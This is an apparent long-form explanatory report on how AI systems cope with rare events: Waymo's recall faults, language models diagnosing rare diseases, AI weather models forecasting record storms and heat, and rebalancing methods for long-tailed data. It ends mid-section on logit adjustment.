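School buses and roadworks are common, and Waymo's fleet, which had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, must have met both many times. The recall reports describe what the software did but not how Waymo trained it, so they can't rule out a shortage of some particular kind of example. They do make such a shortage an unlikely explanation for the first school-bus violations, because that fault appeared with a new software release, when the company had more driving data than ever.

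When the software got its priorities wrong, the situation was a rare combination of common parts, like the traffic break. Waiting for a school bus and keeping out of a bus's way are both common aims, but they seldom conflict. Such conflicts may be easier to prepare for than combinations of objects, because software has far fewer aims than there are things on the road. Twenty aims make only 190 pairs, and engineers could decide in advance which aim should take priority in each. They would still have to check that the software recognises when a rule is relevant and applies it in every setting.

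Scarce data more plausibly explains the problems in construction zones. Cones and signs are common, but workers arrange them differently at each site, and a layout that a person can easily interpret may be unlike anything in the training data. More examples could help with that, but they would not have corrected the remote assistant's answer in Austin. Preventing that kind of mistake would take better training for the assistants or a second check before a car passes a bus.

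The incidents also came in clusters. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. Human drivers make such mistakes too, but Waymo's cars all run the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next to arrive may well do the same. The seven Bay Area incidents are therefore closer to one repeated mistake than to seven independent ones.

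Shared software also lets Waymo repair the whole fleet quickly. In November 2025, it installed the school-bus fix in all 3,067 affected cars within 12 days. New faults can spread the same way. The software version that caused the school-bus problem was in wide use about four weeks after its release date.

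## How well does medical AI recognise rare diseases and unusual presentations?

In published tests, language models have ranked the right rare disease first in about two in five cases, and in about one in five on the hardest large test. They also make mistakes on common diseases when a case doesn't fit the disease's usual pattern. Doctors find many of the same patients hard to diagnose, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a model is worse than a doctor. Most of the tests used models from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

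### Thousands of diseases with few patients each

A disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* that researchers have described more than 7,000 such diseases, which together affect over 300 million people. Other researchers count more than 10,000. An ultra-rare disease affects fewer than one person in a million, or at most about 8,000 people worldwide.

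Patients with rare diseases wait four to eight years on average for a diagnosis. In that time, many have repeated examinations and unnecessary tests, and their disease may get worse without the right treatment. Most doctors see only a few patients with any given rare disease in a career, so they have the same shortage of examples as a model trained on one clinic's records.

### What the pooled studies found

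For a meta-analysis published as a preprint in March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues searched six databases for studies in which a language model had to name a patient's rare disease. They combined 19 usable results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. Their measure was Recall@1, the share of cases in which the system ranked the correct diagnosis first.

The pooled Recall@1 was 43.3% (95% confidence interval 35.1% to 51.6%). Individual results ranged from 19.3% to 82.0%, and by the usual statistical measure, 99.6% of that variation came from real differences between the systems and the tests rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a system would do in a particular hospital.

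Standalone models, which answer from what they learned in training, reached 35.4%. Augmented systems reached 52.5%. These systems look up medical references, work through a case in several steps with tools, or have had extra training on medical data. This comparison mixes different tests, but four of the studies ran a standalone and an augmented version on the same cases, and the augmented version did better in all four, by 4.5 to 36 percentage points.

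Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results as being at high risk of bias, under a strict rule that one serious problem in any of seven areas was enough. But 18 of the 19 had the same problem, possible leakage. The test cases, or the published reports behind them, may have been in the models' training text, so the models could have reproduced known diagnoses instead of working them out. None of the studies tested a system prospectively, on new patients as they arrived, to see whether it led to faster or better diagnoses.

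The tests also included only patients with a rare disease. Recall@1 measures how often a system finds a disease that is present, but not how many false alarms it would raise among ordinary clinic patients.

### Does rarity explain the low scores?

The biggest difference in the meta-analysis was between two collections of test cases. Systems had a pooled Recall@1 of 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store. Ultra-rare diseases make up 29.3% of the diseases in RareBench and 52.8% of those in the Phenopacket Store. We would expect this gap in recall from the log-linear trend if models were trained on less text about rarer diseases.

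Nguyen and colleagues made this comparison only after their planned comparisons failed to explain the variation, and they call it exploratory. Both Phenopacket Store results are for standalone models, while two of the six RareBench results appear to be for augmented systems. The four standalone RareBench results average about 44%. On that basis, augmentation accounts for roughly eight points of the 30-point gap.

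Scores on the other collections fit the pattern only loosely.

| Test collection | Ultra-rare share of diseases | Cases per disease | Recall@1 of standalone models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 2.3 | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 3.7 | 14.6–46.0% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 1.0 | 16.2–19.7% |
| LIRICAL (part of RareBench) | about 45% | 1.5 | 25.7–38.1% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 7.2–8.5 | 15.4–23.6% |

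Across collections, Recall@1 fell by 5.8 points for each ten-point rise in the ultra-rare share. At that rate, the difference in ultra-rare share between RareBench and the Phenopacket Store corresponds to a drop of about 14 points. Even if rarity caused the whole trend, it would explain only about half of the gap between them. The shares are approximate because Nguyen and colleagues could find prevalence data for only 49% of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store.

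MAC Medline fits least well with the idea that rarity alone explains performance. It has almost the same ultra-rare share as RareBench, but standalone models did much worse on it. Its cases come from reports published after 2022, and the one result based on it was the only one of the 19 at low risk of leakage. RareBench's higher scores may therefore partly reflect cases that were in the models' training data.

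Prevalence is also only a stand-in for concept frequency. A disease with a few hundred patients may have a large literature if it interests geneticists. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring what was in the models' training data by counting publications on each disease. They gave seven models the unpublished admission records of 158 patients with nine rare blood diseases, so leakage is unlikely. All seven did badly on the same four diseases, which had far fewer publications in PubMed, the main index of medical research, than most of the others.

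The exception was acquired hemophilia, a bleeding disorder. The models did especially well on it, even though it also had few publications. Yu and colleagues found fewer diagnostic keywords in the patient records for the four difficult diseases than in those for the other five. Models may need few examples to recognise a disease with obvious signs. With only nine diseases, the study can't separate the effect of scarce literature from that of vague signs.

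A better test would give one model cases in the same format, from diseases grouped by how often they appear in its training text. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar request, asking future studies to report results separately for each level of prevalence.

### An older method that needs only a description

Geneticists had programs that suggest rare diseases from a list of signs before language models existed. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy...*, compared seven language models with one such program, Exomiser. Laboratories and national health services, including the UK's Genomic Medicine Service, use Exomiser widely.

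To use the program, someone first translates the patient's signs into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of bodily abnormalities. The terms form a hierarchy, so a specific heart defect also counts as an abnormality of the heart. A database lists the signs of each disease. The program compares the patient's signs with each disease's list and ranks the diseases by how well they match.

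Some signs are more informative than others. In Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases, the number of diseases linked to a single sign ranges from one to more than 1,026, as Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *MIMIC-RD*. A common way for matching programs to allow for this is to weight each sign by its rarity:

weight of a sign = −log₁₀(share of diseases that have it)

If a database holds 10,000 diseases and 1,000 of them cause fatigue, fatigue has a weight of 1, while a sign that belongs to a single disease has a weight of 4. The program can also score partial matches. If the patient has one kind of heart defect and the disease profile lists another, it can score the broader term that covers both, which has a lower weight because more diseases share it.

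Reese and colleagues tested language models and Exomiser, a diagnostic program, on 5,213 published cases from the Phenopacket Store. The cases covered 378 genetic diseases, with an average of 16 coded signs per patient. Exomiser received these codes without any genetic data, and the language models received the same codes as text. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. It placed the right disease in its top ten in 58.5% of cases, compared with 36.8% for o1-preview. The three models built for medicine did worse than all four general ones.

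Matching programs are useful for rare diseases because they need only one good profile of each disease, not hundreds of patients. A specialist can write that profile from a handful of published cases. But the programs depend on people to write the profiles and code each patient's signs, and they can't rank a disease that nobody has described.

The comparison may favour Exomiser. Exomiser received its input in the coded form it was built for, whereas a language model can also read a doctor's notes. Several of the researchers helped develop Exomiser, and its disease profiles may draw on some of the same publications as the test cases. The language models had a similar advantage if those publications were in their training text. The newest general model in the test dates from early 2025, so the result doesn't show whether current models still trail.

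Genetic data helps much more than a better ranking method. In an earlier study of 4,877 patients with known diagnoses, Exomiser used both signs and DNA sequences, and ranked the right gene first in 82.6% of cases. That figure isn't directly comparable, since both the patients and the task, naming a gene, were different. But many rare diseases look so alike that no model could tell them apart by signs alone, however much it was trained.

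### Patients whom doctors had failed to diagnose

Published cases are tidier than cases in the clinic, because the author already knew the diagnosis when choosing which facts to include. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, provides a harder test because it takes patients who are still undiagnosed after extensive examination elsewhere.

*Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the intake summaries of 90 patients at one of the network's sites. All 90 were eventually diagnosed, typically 7.6 years after their first symptoms. OpenAI's GPT-4o included the exact diagnosis in its list of suggestions for 13.3% of them, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so for 10.0%. Both figures would be lower if only the first suggestion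 counted. The network's own doctors had reached the diagnosis by clinical review in 5.6% of cases and diagnosed the rest later.

The researchers report that GPT-4o did significantly better than clinical review (p = 0.001). In their test, they treated the doctors' 5.6% as an exact figure, although it is based on five patients, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. A rough check that treats the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could reasonably be due to chance.

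The way patients reach the network also puts doctors at a disadvantage. Other doctors have already diagnosed the patients whom doctors find easy, so those patients never apply, but nobody has screened out the patients whom a language model would find easy. The result is still encouraging for using models as a second opinion, since a list that takes five seconds and costs three cents helped with some patients whom doctors had been unable to diagnose for years. GPT-4o named the right condition, though not always the exact genetic subtype, for 23.3% of patients.

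A newer system, CaBot, did much better on similar patients. Buckley, Conci and colleagues built it to search 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers before writing a diagnosis (*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, 2025). They tested it, with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, on 72 letters in which doctors referred patients to the network. They report that CaBot identified the working diagnosis in 69.4% of cases, counting answers that got only the broad category right. It named the specific disease or gene in 63.9% of cases, and its top pick was correct in 48.6%.

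Even these figures may be too high. The network had fully evaluated and diagnosed only 26 of the 72 patients. For the other 46, the researchers compared CaBot's answer with the network's leading guess, which was based on the records and could be wrong. Some letters also seem to have mentioned the diagnosis. Among 26 letters that didn't, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in eight cases (30.8%) and ranked the right diagnosis first in six (23.1%).

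Eight cases out of 26 is about 31%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 15% and 50%. The 31% estimate is more than twice GPT-4o's 13.3%, which suggests real progress. However, the patients and documents differed, and CaBot had a newer model and a search tool, so the cause of any improvement is unclear.

Buckley and colleagues also compared CaBot, using an earlier model, with expert doctors on teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five physicians read CaBot's written reasoning alongside that of the expert who originally discussed the case. They correctly identified the source in only 26% of 62 judgements, and they rated CaBot's reasoning higher. Journals choose such cases because they contain all the clues needed for a diagnosis, so experts don't benefit from their advantage in deciding what to ask or examine.

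### Rare diseases in ordinary hospital notes

Most patients with a rare disease go to ordinary hospitals rather than special programmes, and they often have several other illnesses. Eiz AlDin and colleagues built their test, MIMIC-RD, from the records of 1,000 hospital patients. Software searched the notes for rare diseases, and medical students confirmed that 145 patients had at least one. The software then extracted an average of about 128 signs from each of these patients' records, compared with 16 in Reese and colleagues' cases.

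Most of those signs probably had nothing to do with the rare disease. Five open models had to identify the disease from the full list. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the correct disease first 20.3% of the time and in its top ten 40.1% of the time. A version of Llama 3 with extra medical training did worse, at 9.5% and 26.3%.

The models did worst when a rare disease also presented unusually. Nearly all the patients, including those the models misdiagnosed, had at least one sign that Orphanet lists for their disease. But patients whose disease the models identified had many of the listed signs, while those whose disease they missed had fewer, or had signs that seldom occur with it.

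MIMIC-RD is more realistic than a set of published reports, but only in some ways. The models were given a list of codes without dates, test values or scans, which a doctor would also find hard to use. A doctor had already named every disease in the test in the notes, so the test leaves out patients whose rare disease nobody noticed, who have the most to gain from such a system.

### Common diseases that look unusual

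A model trained on thousands of examples of a disease can still miss it in a patient with an atypical presentation, meaning signs that differ from the usual pattern. Heart attacks, for example, are common, and most patients feel chest pain, but a few feel only discomfort in the throat. Counting how often heart attacks appear in the training data won't show how rare these atypical cases are.

Atypical presentations are a well-known cause of human error. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 papers on the subject, nearly all of which linked such presentations to missed, wrong or late diagnoses. In a Chinese study, doctors misdiagnosed 57% of patients whose main symptom of heart trouble was throat discomfort. In a small US experiment, 35% of physicians misdiagnosed a stroke with atypical, mild symptoms,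 while none misdiagnosed a typical stroke. Up to 30% of internal medicine patients may have an atypical presentation.

Harada and colleagues sort signs by what they suggest to a doctor. Primary features are the textbook signs, such as chest pain in a heart attack. Suggestive features are less classic but still bring the disease to mind. Uncommon features occur in the disease, but rarely. Chameleon features are typical of some other disease, as when a stroke causes only psychiatric symptoms. In the cases doctors got wrong, the primary features were usually absent. Chameleon features seem especially dangerous because they give the doctor a good reason to choose the wrong diagnosis, though only one paper in the review described that pattern.

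The size of the effect is uncertain. Fewer than two-thirds of the papers defined "atypical", and their definitions differed. A reviewer who knows that a doctor missed the diagnosis may also be more likely to call the case atypical.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models make a similar mistake. It is named after the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar solution when the problem has changed. The test consists of 5,383 pairs of invented patients with 49 common diseases. The second patient in each pair is almost identical to the first, but the deciding evidence is different, which changes the correct diagnosis.

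In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain and is short of breath. He and a relative have both had a collapsed lung before, and the right answer is that he has another one. The altered version changes only his own history, replacing the earlier collapsed lung with a blood clot in a deep vein. The right answer is then a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs and can kill quickly. A model without special help answered "collapsed lung" both times.

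Chen and colleagues measured how often this happened with a trap rate:

trap rate = pairs where the model kept the old diagnosis ÷ pairs where it got the first patient right

Both numbers are based only on pairs in which the model diagnosed the first patient correctly, so the trap rate excludes errors caused by failing to recognise the first disease. The researchers tested 17 existing models and systems and one of their own.

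| System | First patient right | Both patients right | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| ECR-Agent (built on Qwen3-32B) | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% |

Out of 100 pairs of patients, GPT-5 diagnosed the first patient correctly in about 54. In 28 of those, it then wrongly gave the second patient the same diagnosis. It diagnosed the second patient correctly in 16 and gave a different wrong answer in the other ten. In more than a third of the errors, its written reasoning left out the evidence that had changed between the two patients.

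Chen and colleagues' results suggest that greater general ability had not stopped models from missing contrary evidence. The results only weakly support their conclusion that stronger models miss it more because they have stronger expectations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did have high trap rates, but Baichuan-M2, a medical model with lower accuracy, had the highest, at 66.1%. GPT-5 also got both patients right more often than any other existing model.

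ECR-Agent, the researchers' own system, lists the patient's findings, looks up which evidence separates the candidate diseases, and lowers the score of any disease whose expected signs are missing. This cut the trap rate by about ten points compared with the model it was built on. Part of that advantage probably comes from the 853 cases it had already worked through from the same source as the test. It still diagnosed both patients correctly in fewer than a quarter of pairs.

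Chen and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by choosing patients for whom the right diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally probable. This helps explain why even the best existing model got only about half of the first patients right. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1% of them. But the researchers report no scores for doctors on the same test, so we don't know whether doctors would make fewer mistakes.

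A test that allows only one answer may also overstate the danger. An emergency doctor who suspected a collapsed lung or a clot would order scans before deciding. A model that ranked the clot second could still save the patient if someone considered its second suggestion.

### What happens when a doctor sees the model's answer

In practice, a doctor would usually see a model's suggestions before deciding on a diagnosis. Yu and colleagues tested this with 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels of experience, from doctors just out of residency to consultants in blood diseases. Each doctor diagnosed five patients from the study's records. They first answered alone, then saw ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, then read the model's reasoning. They could change their answer at each step.

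The less experienced doctors became significantly more accurate, but the specialists did not. The specialists had less room to improve, and there were so few of them that the study could easily have missed a small benefit. When the model's list didn't include the right disease, doctors often failed to improve, and some did worse than they had on their own.

In the 158 admission records, models and doctors tended to struggle with the same patients, which limits how well each can catch the other's mistakes. The better the admitting doctor's diagnosis, the higher the models tended to rank the right disease, with a correlation of 0.65. There were exceptions in both directions, so a second opinion from a model still has some value. But junior doctors are the least able to notice when a model is wrong about a difficult patient.

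## Can a model forecast a disaster stronger than any it was trained on?

The answer seems to depend on whether the training data contains a similar disaster from somewhere else. An AI weather model trained without severe tropical cyclones failed to forecast the strongest ones. When researchers removed severe cyclones in only one ocean region from the training data, the model still forecast many of that region's strongest storms. The newest AI systems appear to forecast record heat better than the leading physics-based system, but they still tend to underestimate cyclones' peak winds.

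Researchers can test how a model handles events it wasn't trained on more directly in weather than in driving or medicine, because they can delete every severe storm from a public dataset, retrain the model and see what changes. Outsiders can't tell whether a certain kind of road closure was in Waymo's training data.

### Two ways to forecast

A physics-based model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of motion to calculate what happens next. It has to approximate processes smaller than its grid, such as individual storm clouds, but the equations apply to a record storm as much as to an ordinary one. An AI weather model learns from past weather instead. FourCastNet, for example, takes 20 atmospheric variables from around the globe and predicts their values six hours later, having been trained to match the weather that actually followed. To forecast five days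 ahead, it takes 20 such steps, each starting from the result of the last, with no constraint that the results obey the laws of physics.

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models.

### Deleting the strongest storms

A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 after deleting every atmospheric snapshot in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale,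 and a quarter of the data overall. As a control, they trained another version with a random quarter of the data removed but all the severe storms left in.

They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. The model trained on all the data and the control both forecast these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The model trained without severe storms forecast pressures that barely dropped below 980 hectopascals. When its forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, this model predicted that the storm would weaken.

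In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Two models had severe storms in their training data, and almost all of the 255 forecasts from each reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. A third model was trained without severe storms. All of its forecasts began with Lee weakening, and none got below 980 hectopascals in five days. Anyone relying on the third model's forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong.

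Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. The three models were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well, because the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone aren't rare.

### Stronger storms and new places

The model trained without severe tropical storms still had low pressures in its training data, because strong storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hectopascals. Those storms didn't help it forecast severe tropical cyclones, because they didn't include examples of how a tropical cyclone becomes severe. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, and their strongest winds are near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature contrasts, and their pressure and wind are less closely linked.

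Sun and colleagues also trained one model without severe storms from the Western Pacific and another without those from the North Atlantic. Each model was tested on Category 5 storms from the region where its training data had no severe ones. It predicted that all of them would strengthen, many to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. The model trained without severe Western Pacific storms did about as well as the one trained on everything for three of the 13 storms there. It may have done worse on the rest simply because it was trained on fewer severe storms, since the Western Pacific had about half of the world's severe cyclones.

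FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about severe cyclones in one place to another, but it couldn't extrapolate from weak cyclones to severe ones. Other models may also be able to transfer what they learn between places. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. For a cyclone stronger than any on Earth since 1979, the training data would contain no similar storm from any location.

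The deletion test was harder than most real record storms would be, because it left a gap between Category 2 and Category 5, and a new record usually exceeds the old one by much less. Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, partly because it takes relatively little compute to train. They expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that StormGen, a different kind of model that generates plausible rainstorms, passed a similar test. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, and it still generated many storms in the missing range. But they had instructed it to produce an extreme storm. FourCastNet had to predict without such an instruction that a storm was about to become extreme, which is what a warning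 requires.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied far more events. It compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For each grid square on land and each calendar month, any value beyond the 1979–2017 range counted as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are not independent events, because many neighbouring squares broke records in the same heatwave. Not all of them were disasters either, since an unusually mild January night can count as a heat record.

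The AI models generally did better than HRES across all weather in 2020, although Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. On record-breaking events, HRES did better than all three at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), especially short ones. The AI models predicted too few records, and their temperature forecasts were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

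Two preprints from October 2026 dispute that conclusion: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026). Both point out that these AI models learn to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that 38, 40 and 42°C are equally likely and the record is 41°C. The average is 40°C, so even a perfect average forecast is two degrees too low whenever the record is broken. If researchers look only at record days, they will therefore find that such forecasts are too low, and by more when the record is broken by a larger margin.

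This explains the pattern in the AI models' errors, but not why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model. In the example, such a run would give 38, 40 or 42°C with equal chance, regardless of the actual temperature. On record days it would also be two degrees too low on average, with a larger root mean square error of about 2.6 degrees. Averaging should also matter least at short lead times, when the possible outcomes are still close together, but HRES had its largest advantage there.

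HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, and the choice of reference data may be part of it. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 both to select the records and to score the AI models, but they scored HRES against ECMWF's operational data. Where ERA5 overstates the temperature, a square is more likely to count as a record, and the error lowers only the AI models' scores. HRES also won when both sides were scored against the operational data, but HRES's forecasts start from that data. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020 and found that the ranking of models can reverse when only the reference changes.

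### Forecasting probabilities instead

Comparing probabilities avoids the problem with averages. Forecasters run a model many times with small differences, and the share of runs that exceed the record is the forecast probability of breaking it. They can then score the result with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it stands. Because the average score includes days without a record, a model can't improve it by always predicting records.

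Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of land temperatures in 2022 from two AI systems, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs. They also tested the ensemble after a standard statistical correction based on its past errors.

| System | Improvement in Brier score for record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | – | 39–45% |
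| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

In London on 19 July 2022, every run of the physics ensemble was too cool even 12 hours ahead, while the AI systems still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. But correcting the physics ensemble's forecasts brought its miss rate down to that of the AI systems, so many of its misses came from runs that were too cool and too similar to one another, which is fairly easy to fix.

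The result also depends on what counts as a record. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases in 2022 and the operational data contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the AI systems no longer performed consistently better. They did perform better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were still hotter than every AI run, while 62–63% were hotter than every run of the physics ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a station measures one spot and each forecast value covers a square up to about 28 kilometres wide.

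WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so some of the records in this test may not have been new to it. To avoid this problem, Van Velthoven and colleagues counted only values beyond the 1979–2021 range. They tested four AI ensembles, on a much coarser grid, at thresholds increasingly far past the old record. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at almost every threshold and lead time. Their advantage on heat grew as the threshold rose, partly because the physics ensemble predicted extreme heat records too often. If the AI forecasts were capped near the old record, that advantage would be expected to shrink. For wind, the AI advantage did shrink at higher thresholds and longer lead times.

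These results make it unlikely that models are generally unable to forecast local records, at least for temperature. They are weaker evidence about events that are unprecedented worldwide. A temperature that would set a July record in London is ordinary in many other places, so a model may be able to apply what it learned from those places to London.

### Cyclones, and what forecasting centres use

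Cyclone winds remain a weak point for AI models. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the physics ensemble in about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. Both models were trained first on ERA5, which understates the strongest winds, and then on operational data. Their underestimates may therefore come partly from the training data, and more years of the same data wouldn't correct that part of the error.

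In *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), Google DeepMind claims that its WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning of cyclones. Planning an evacuation requires forecasts of a storm's strength as well as its path.

In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 papers and found a similar split. AI models mostly do better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, physics-based models tend to do better on intensity, and the evidence on extreme rain is mixed. The review favours physics-based models for record-breaking events, but it left out preprints, so it doesn't count the two October studies. Some of the largest and most consistent gains came from hybrid systems, which use machine learning to correct a physics-based forecast or connect the two kinds of model.

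ECMWF has also built its own AI model, AIFS. Olivetti and colleagues, whose work the review covers, estimated how much money its warnings of extreme temperature and wind would save compared with those from HRES. HRES caught more of the extremes, so it was worth more where protection is cheap relative to the damage, while AIFS raised fewer false alarms and was worth more where protection is expensive. Which model did better also depended on the place and the type of weather. For a disaster that could kill many people, a missed warning usually does far more harm than a false alarm, which favours the model that catches more events.

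### Lessons for other emergencies

Other developers could run the same deletion test by removing a known danger from the training data, retraining the model and seeing how it handles that danger. This would give some idea of how the model might fail on dangers that nobody has listed. Sun and colleagues trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, each of which took about a week on four processors. Doing the same with a large modern language model would take far more computing power.

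The results also suggest that developers should collect examples from other places, provided the same causes are at work there. A hospital that has never had a patient with Addison's disease can use another hospital's records, because the disease works the same way in both. Examples that only look similar may not help, as the storms outside the tropics showed.

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere, an advantage that is hard to reproduce in other fields. They can use these equations to simulate storms beyond the historical record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) turned an ordinary hurricane's starting conditions into a storm stronger than Hurricane Sandy. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), AI weather models also depend on physics-based models for their training data and usually for their starting conditions.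 Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model side by side, and a large disagreement between them could alert forecasters to a possible error. No equations predict where a road crew will put its cones, so a driverless car has no equivalent check.

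## Can training methods correct for unbalanced data, and has pretraining made them unnecessary?

Rebalancing can stop a model from overlooking classes that have few training examples. Pretraining on web data helps even more when the rare classes are common on the web. But a pretrained model still needs rebalancing when developers adapt it to unbalanced data. Rebalancing makes better use of the examples a model has, but it can't teach the model anything that isn't in them.

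In Sun and colleagues' test, FourCastNet's training data contained no severe tropical cyclones. More often, a training set contains a few examples of a rare kind among many common ones. Image-recognition researchers call learning from such data long-tailed recognition, and they mostly use three benchmarks, which *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) describes.

| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | Images per class |
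|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 kinds of object | 115,800 | 5 to 1,280 |
| Places-LT | 365 kinds of place | 62,500 | 5 to 4,980 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 species | 437,500 | 2 to 1,000 |

The test images are balanced, so every class counts equally. In the results below, common classes have more than 100 training images and rare classes have fewer than 20.

### What the older methods change

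An image classifier turns a picture into features, a list of numbers that describe it, and uses them to calculate a score, or logit, for each class. It picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts both steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. When the data is unbalanced, most of the loss comes from common classes, so the model learns to favour them. Researchers had developed several families of correction before 2025, and *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) reviews most of them.

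Developers can resample the data by repeating images from rare classes or leaving out some from common ones. But repeating five photographs a hundred times still gives the model only five different examples, and leaving out common images discards information.

A class-weighted loss leaves the data unchanged but makes mistakes on rare classes count for more, usually in inverse proportion to the class's frequency. In ImageNet-LT, an image from the smallest class would then count as much as 256 images from the largest, even if its label were wrong. Weighting also has little effect once a model fits all its training images, as large networks often do, because the loss is then close to zero for every class and multiplying it by 256 changes it very little.

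Another family of methods requires the correct class to outscore the others by a wider margin when that class is rare. This leaves room for new images that differ from the few in the training set. In one such method, LDAM, the margin is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the class's frequency, according to *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023). A class with 1/10,000 as many examples as another therefore gets a margin ten times as wide.

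In decoupled training, the model first learns its features from the unbalanced data, and developers then retrain or rescale only the part that turns features into scores. This makes sense if unbalanced data harms the scores more than the features. One version assumes that the model gives rare classes smaller weights (the numbers that multiply the features), so it scales those weights up. Menon and colleagues found that this assumption held with one common training algorithm. With another, called Adam, the weights for rare classes were about the same size as those for common classes or larger, and the correction did not help.

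Logit adjustment corrects the model's scores based on how often each class appears in the training data. The families of methods overlap, and *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) classifies logit adjustment as both a score correction and a margin method.

### How logit adjustment works

The formula is:

adjusted score = score − τ × log(the class's share of the training data)

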